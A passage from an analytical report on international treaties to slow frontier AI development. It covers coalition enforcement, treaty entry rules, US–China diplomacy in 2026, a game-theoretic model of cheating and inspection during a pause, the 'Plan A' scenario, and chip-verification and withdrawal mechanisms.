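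Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the coalition, and would need permission to sell those states other advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use, but the coalition could withdraw this access. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

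A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and would then face the same threats as any other outsider. In Barrett's terms, these penalties would make a larger coalition stable by reducing what a state gains outside it. The penalties work only if the remaining members would carry them out against a nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence.

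A modest rate cap would require less oversight of other states. If the United States and China agreed to at most one new model generation a year for two or three years, the coalition could probably leave most small states alone. It would need to monitor only those with enough compute to exceed the cap or a chance of stealing a leading model.

### When the limit takes effect

A treaty also needs a rule for when it starts to bind those who have signed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, was to take effect once at least 11 states had ratified it and those states accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricts. Under this rule no single country could block the treaty, and it took effect in January 1989.

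The protocol also gave countries economic reasons to join. Members stopped buying the restricted chemicals from non-members and later stopped selling to them. Non-members that proved they were keeping to the limits could be exempted. Each country that joined shrank the market open to those still outside. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. Every country eventually joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett gives much of the credit to this combination of trade restrictions and payments.

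A rate cap could similarly start once its members owned a certain share of the world's AI compute. But the United States has three quarters of the world's AI clusters, so it could meet a two-thirds threshold by itself. Only a threshold above 85% would make China's membership necessary. Share of compute is also an imperfect measure of whose membership matters. If the danger depends on the most capable model, one outsider close to the frontier is a greater risk than ten countries with many chips but no leading developer.

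The trade restrictions would apply to AI more directly. Members could limit chips, rented compute and access to their best models to one another and any outsider that kept to the cap. That would put heavy pressure on the UAE or France, which have no other large-scale source of advanced chips. It would put less pressure on China, which is already under many such restrictions and makes more of its own chips each year. Ozone was also an easier case because industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas a developer that wants to be first has no alternative to moving fast.

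The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a stricter rule. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats drew up the list. In 2025, nine of those ratifications were still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed the treaty. It has had some influence even though it is not in force. Between 1999 and 2025, only North Korea is known to have carried out nuclear test explosions.

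A list of required parties protects each member from being bound while a major rival stays free. Like the three-lab contract, it also removes the reward for holding out. But a required party that prefers racing can block the limit for everyone, and 44 required parties are very likely to include one. A list of two states might be manageable for a rate cap, but a list of companies would soon be out of date. One written in January 2023 would have left out xAI and DeepSeek, which were founded later that year.

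A cap could combine the two rules by requiring both the United States and China to join before it starts, then using trade restrictions and payments to bring in everyone else. The MIRI draft follows roughly this plan.

### Why followers may refuse

Developers behind the leader may see a limit as a way to keep them there. "Whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share," Bellamy told NPR. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objects that a slowdown the leading companies arranged privately would protect those that already have the most compute, capital and customers. The search company Perplexity urges scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that would protect its own position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that smaller companies would have to sell to a leader or close.

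In September 2026, four users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now also known as SpaceXAI), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that paid subscriptions would improve more slowly as a result.

Companies behind the leaders would profit from catching up, just as the leaders would profit from staying ahead, so both have a financial stake in how the danger is judged. A follower that takes the danger seriously still has a reason to accept a limit, because it is less likely than the leader to win the race but would suffer as much from a catastrophe. A follower that thinks the danger is remote would see the limit only as a lost chance to win.

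Chinese critics make a similar argument about countries. Amodei's September essay warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. After it appeared, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) reports that Beijing also associated the calls for a slowdown with a Cold War playbook. mtslive notes that Chinese leaders have publicly opposed "new historical injustices" in AI.

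Donald Trump suspects the opposite. He wrote of the fears behind a slowdown that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Each government thus expects a limit to favour the other, and either could be right, depending on how the limit is designed. If every developer may release one new generation a year, followers stay about as far behind as they were and the American lead survives, so Beijing has little reason to sign. A ceiling on capability would let followers advance at full speed until they reached it. China would catch up, which gives Washington little reason to sign.

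Compensation might persuade a party to join when joining would otherwise leave it worse off. In the three-lab example, the third lab loses 13 points by joining, and the other two each gain 72. They could pay it several times its loss and still be much better off. However, the three labs start level, so these figures do not show what a lagging country would demand. Payments to holdouts also give every party a reason to be the last to sign.

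Besides money, the leaders could offer smaller companies cheap access to their models or let anyone well below the frontier advance without restriction. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The obvious offer to China would be chips, but supplying them would leave the United States more exposed if the agreement collapsed, so Washington might prefer to offer rented compute or access to models.

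### Where Washington and Beijing stood

By December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI risk, but not about limiting the pace of development. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He kept chip export controls out of the proposal.

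Five days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced such a channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Shared tests could help define a future limit, but the countries can share them without slowing AI development.

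Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements after the meeting did not include this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control.

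Trump's own remarks are mixed. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he announced "joint guardrails" after the summit and spoke of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He had also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent treats military safeguards as separate from the race, in which he thinks the United States "must stay ahead". He also argues that American developers must stay at the frontier to defend the country against attacks that use Chinese models. A succession limit would conflict with that aim unless it preserved the American lead.

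Some Americans want to go much further. Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama, has called for a negotiated freeze in which both countries stop training and releasing new models until they can be sure of keeping control. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. Neither proposal was government policy.

The disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) listed tariff cuts and the future of the two countries' trade truce among the unfinished business expected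 there.

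## Whether an agreement holds once it is signed

An agreement can fail even after every country that matters has joined, because a member may sign, let its rival slow down, and secretly continue at full speed. An outsider that races does so openly, so members can see it catching up and restart in time, but a member that cheats may close most of the gap before anyone notices.

### Two countries that cannot see inside each other's laboratories

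Gan models the problem as a game between a leader and a follower that have agreed to pause. Each can keep the pause or secretly advance.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

In Gan's model, each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at another 4. The two countries split the value of control equally unless only one advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose these values for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values of survival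 and control.

Without monitoring, this is another prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and get 1.0 each.

### How much monitoring is enough

Suppose inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months to respond before the advance becomes decisive. The chance that the cheat escapes detection for all of that time is e^(−mw). A cheat that escapes gets 3.2. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts, both race, and the cheat gets 1.0. Cheating does not pay as long as

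3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of a pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so w is 12 and deterrence takes at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would need 31 months on average to discover a cheat.

The burden of monitoring also has to be smaller than the gain from cooperation. Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of m findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible because the required rate, 0.032, is below this limit. It is not guaranteed, because a country that expects the other to cheat still does better by cheating too.

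Deterring a country from cheating takes much less monitoring than reliably catching one that cheats. At 0.032 findings a month, a country that cheated would have a 68% chance of success. That rate is enough to deter a government that weighs the payoffs as Gan does, but it gives little protection against one that misjudges its chances or values control more highly. Even at 0.056 findings a month, the most either country would accept, cheating would succeed about half the time. Reducing its chances to 10% would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times that limit.

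### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Compute keeps growing while capability research is paused, doubling every six months in Gan's model. The gap between the two countries stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and closes it faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed a month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
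| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than accept the inspections. Their preference changes in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months (0.383/0.056).

An inspection standard that is fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. If the treaty gives inspectors a year to detect a breach and a follower starts advancing in month 12, inspectors who discover it ten months later still meet the standard. But the follower overtook the leader after 8.6 months. Gan suggests a detection deadline that shortens over time or an earlier restart.

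The growth of compute explains why the agreement weakens, but the date depends on Gan's other inputs. He varies them one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
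| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's progress instead of 81% | Month 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

The proposed pause lasts 36 months. A party that cheats would need 4.2 months to catch up, so cheating that begins after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ends. The half-price agreement therefore lasts for as long as cheating could succeed.

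Equal safety research helps an agreement hold because it makes cooperation safer without helping a country that cheats. In Gan's illustration, it reduces the risk under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%. Each country then has more to lose by cheating and is willing to pay more for monitoring.

Agreements are hardest to sustain between closely matched rivals. If the rivals start level, any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead, so the size of a decisive lead matters. Cooperation between equals lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes a year's worth of full-speed progress, but never starts if it takes only six months' worth.

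The dates also depend on how dangerous a race would be, and the agreement is weak when that risk is either very high or fairly low. In Gan's takeoff scenario, where racing carries an 80% risk, the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost at once.

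All the baseline dates assume that the follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the level at which the leader paused. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that is overtaken during a 36-month pause still finishes the takeoff first, so the follower's cheating matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If only finishing first counts, the greater worry is a leader that cheats, since it could complete its takeoff while the follower waits. By Gan's formula, there would be too little time to stop it from around month 23.

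### What a longer joint pause achieves

If both countries keep the agreement, longer pauses greatly reduce the risk, provided that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes the takeoff. Gan puts the chance of a catastrophe at 80% if both race, 27% after a 12-month joint pause, 7% after 24 months, 2.3% after 36 and 1.5% after 48, so most of the reduction comes in the first two years.

If the danger continues until both countries have finished takeoff, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 79%, compared with 99% for a race. The follower still goes through its own takeoff after the pause, and its safety research is slower.

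The results also depend on a fast takeoff. Gan also considers a full-speed takeoff that lasts 36 months instead of 18, again assuming that the danger ends with the first arrival. In that case, a 24-month pause leaves a risk of 26% and a 36-month pause leaves 10%. The follower accounts for almost nine of those ten percentage points. If the agreement also requires equal safety research, the risk after a 36-month pause drops to 1.5%. Such a clause would be worth having even if it didn't prolong the agreement.

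### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a much longer agreement called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Before the pause, they raise a common ceiling on capability at the same rate, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

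Each country declares its chips and lets the other inspect them. Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of the scenario, reports that the planners expect to trace about 98.5% of existing chips, because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers keep customer records. The chips then move to licensed data centres that both sides audit. The planners estimate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining 1.5%. If so, the more urgent threat is a country that suddenly uses its declared chips for forbidden purposes.

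Plan A addresses this threat through mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains, nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep running. A country that detected a breach could withhold permission and destroy the data centres.

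A harsher penalty reduces the amount of monitoring needed. In Gan's game, a player caught cheating still receives 1.0, the same payoff as from racing. If it received 0 instead, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would fall from 32% to 22%.

Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, doubts that the threat would work. Under the plan, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an uncontrolled takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would last a year with 2030 compute would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would last about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, which still leaves very little time to detect a breach, agree on what it means and respond. With a two-week window and Gan's other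 inputs unchanged, deterrence would require about 14 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

Forethought worries most that a country would not carry out its threat to attack a cheat. Unlike nuclear deterrence, Plan A requires the injured country to attack first, even though the cheat would probably destroy that country's data centres in return. The injured country would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, so most of both economies would be at stake.

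China would have less reason to act than the United States. By 2040 it would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but if both sides destroyed everything within reach, only chips in storage would remain, and the United States would have ten times as many of those. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then cause the disaster the agreement was meant to prevent.

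Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A explains how to make compute visible but has no real decision procedures. That gap would matter most if the two countries disagreed about whether a breach had happened.

### Would freezing compute stop the clock?

In Gan's equations, only the growth of compute shortens the follower's catch-up time during a pause. Freezing the number of chips would therefore stop that time from shrinking, and slower growth would make it shrink more slowly. If compute doubled once a year instead of twice, the catch-up time would take at least twice as long to fall to 6.9 months. The baseline agreement could then last through a 36-month pause.

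Plan A limits growth only loosely at first. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a cap of fourfold annual growth in the production of compute and robots, the same growth rate Gan assumes. According to figures Forethought quotes, growth slows after 2034, with compute doubling about every 18 months. That would lengthen Gan's 18.9 months to at least 57 months, close to the five years that Plan A's pause is meant to last.

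However, this calculation assumes a follower with little compute of its own, but by 2035 China would have far more chips and access to American algorithms. For two equal countries, Gan's formula gives about 31 months at the slower growth rate if a year's worth of progress is decisive. Even that figure is generous, because it starts with a response window of a year rather than the days or weeks Forethought expects.

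Algorithms could also keep improving during a freeze on chips. At the rate of improvement cited in the MIRI draft agreement, the same chips could do three times as much after a year of the freeze, close to the fourfold growth in Gan's model. To prevent this, the agreement would have to restrict research as well.

Forethought would still start by freezing hardware and let capabilities rise slowly through better software, because if the agreement broke down, there would be less idle compute for a race. It concedes that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that do not, and that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. But governments can add chips later if the freeze proves a mistake, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had.

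*Additional research for Plan A* describes a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms, and calls it "more enforceable" than the published plan. A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* thinks that heavy restrictions on compute supply could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

### What inspectors could detect, and how quickly

Inspectors could begin counting chips at once. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using data centre visits and security cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. These measures require access but no new technology. Cameras might reveal a removal within hours, while inspectors counting chips could miss it until their next visit. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could expose many other breaches, though nobody can predict when.

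Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart judge that most methods for this need years of research. One of the more promising methods would restrict the data connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' requests but not, efficiently, for a large training run. It would need only small changes to existing technology.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes another approach, in which devices record the data passing through a network and inspectors check random samples of the records in a secure facility. The inspectors could tell training from inference and confirm that a data centre runs only approved models. A forum version of the overview warns that checking only totals, such as the share of compute used for training, would not be enough. That would be a problem for an international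 version of the AI Futures Project's compute floors, which are defined by such shares.

Rival governments have not yet tested a system like this on each other, so its detection time is unknown. Gan's baseline allows an average detection time of 31 months at the start of a pause and about 19 months in month 18. Regular inspections might be fast enough to meet those limits, at least for breaches that involve moving or adding chips. In the later years of Plan A, detection might have to happen within days or hours.

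A halt would be easier to check than a succession limit that still allowed some progress. Under a halt, any training run for a new frontier model is a breach. If each country may build one new model a year, inspectors also have to decide whether a run belongs to the permitted model or to the one after it.

Estimates of how long it would take to develop the necessary monitoring equipment changed little between 2024 and 2026. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test a secure processor to attach to existing AI chips in less than two years. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that the monitoring technology for Plan A was one to two years away. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports some progress on modifying chips so that they can only run finished models. The AI Futures Project says that if a crisis forced a pause before this work was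 complete, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

Political obstacles could remain even with good verification equipment. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers some agreements verifiable but expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. A limit on training in large data centres would avoid many of these difficulties, unless governments insisted on exempting military sites.

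### Leaving by the rules and answering a cheat

A country that no longer wants a limit is more likely to cheat if it has no lawful way out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties, but none of these treaties sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. They mainly cover what happens when one state wants to leave early.

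Finke recommends a fixed initial period for an AI agreement that caps the compute used in training. A new organisation, founded at the start of that period, would decide by the end of it which conditions must hold before developers can safely go further. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but developers who expect no renewal can spend the last months preparing to race. Conditions set by experts would track the danger more closely, though governments may disagree with the experts or resent giving up the decision.

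Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, compared with 12 months in the MIRI draft. Finke bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, about four months. An outsider could build one in that time, so members must be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead.

Even four months' notice makes an open exit much less dangerous than a secret one. In Gan's baseline, a follower that gave notice in month 20 could not lawfully advance until month 24 and would then need another 5.7 months to catch up, so the leader would have almost ten months' warning.

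Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a material breach by one side lets the other suspend a two-party treaty, but normally only after three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. A country that discovers a breach of an AI treaty cannot safely wait that long. Interpolation between Gan's figures suggests that a three-month delay would end his baseline agreement around month seven. An AI treaty would therefore need a clause that released the other members as soon as inspectors confirmed a breach.

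| Mechanism | What triggers it | Delay | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A fixed date | Known in advance | New conditions or no limit |
| Withdrawal | One country's notice | Four months in Finke's proposal | That country may advance |
| Release | A confirmed breach | None, if automatic | Everyone may advance |
| Withheld permission | A breach, or one country's suspicion | Potentially minutes | The suspect's chips stop |

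Automatic release removes the delay but ends the restraint that the agreement was meant to secure. A false finding of cheating would also end that restraint, and Gan's model does not include false findings. Release deters cheating only if the other members would restart, which they might not do if they thought a race was likely to kill them.

Hardware could offer a better response to cheating. Finke describes proposals in which the signatories jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can stop the others' development by withholding its key. A country could then stop a cheater without ending its own pause and joining a race it feared. The secure processors that Scher and Thiergart describe could provide some of this control, since they can restrict which other chips a chip communicates with.

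Such keys would also let each government shut down the other's AI services during an unrelated dispute. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty second only to judging the danger accurately, and countries that value sovereignty that highly may refuse to give a rival this power. Finke hopes for such hardware but assumes that the signatories will not have it. Without it, a great power that cheated would suffer little material harm and would mainly risk its reputation.
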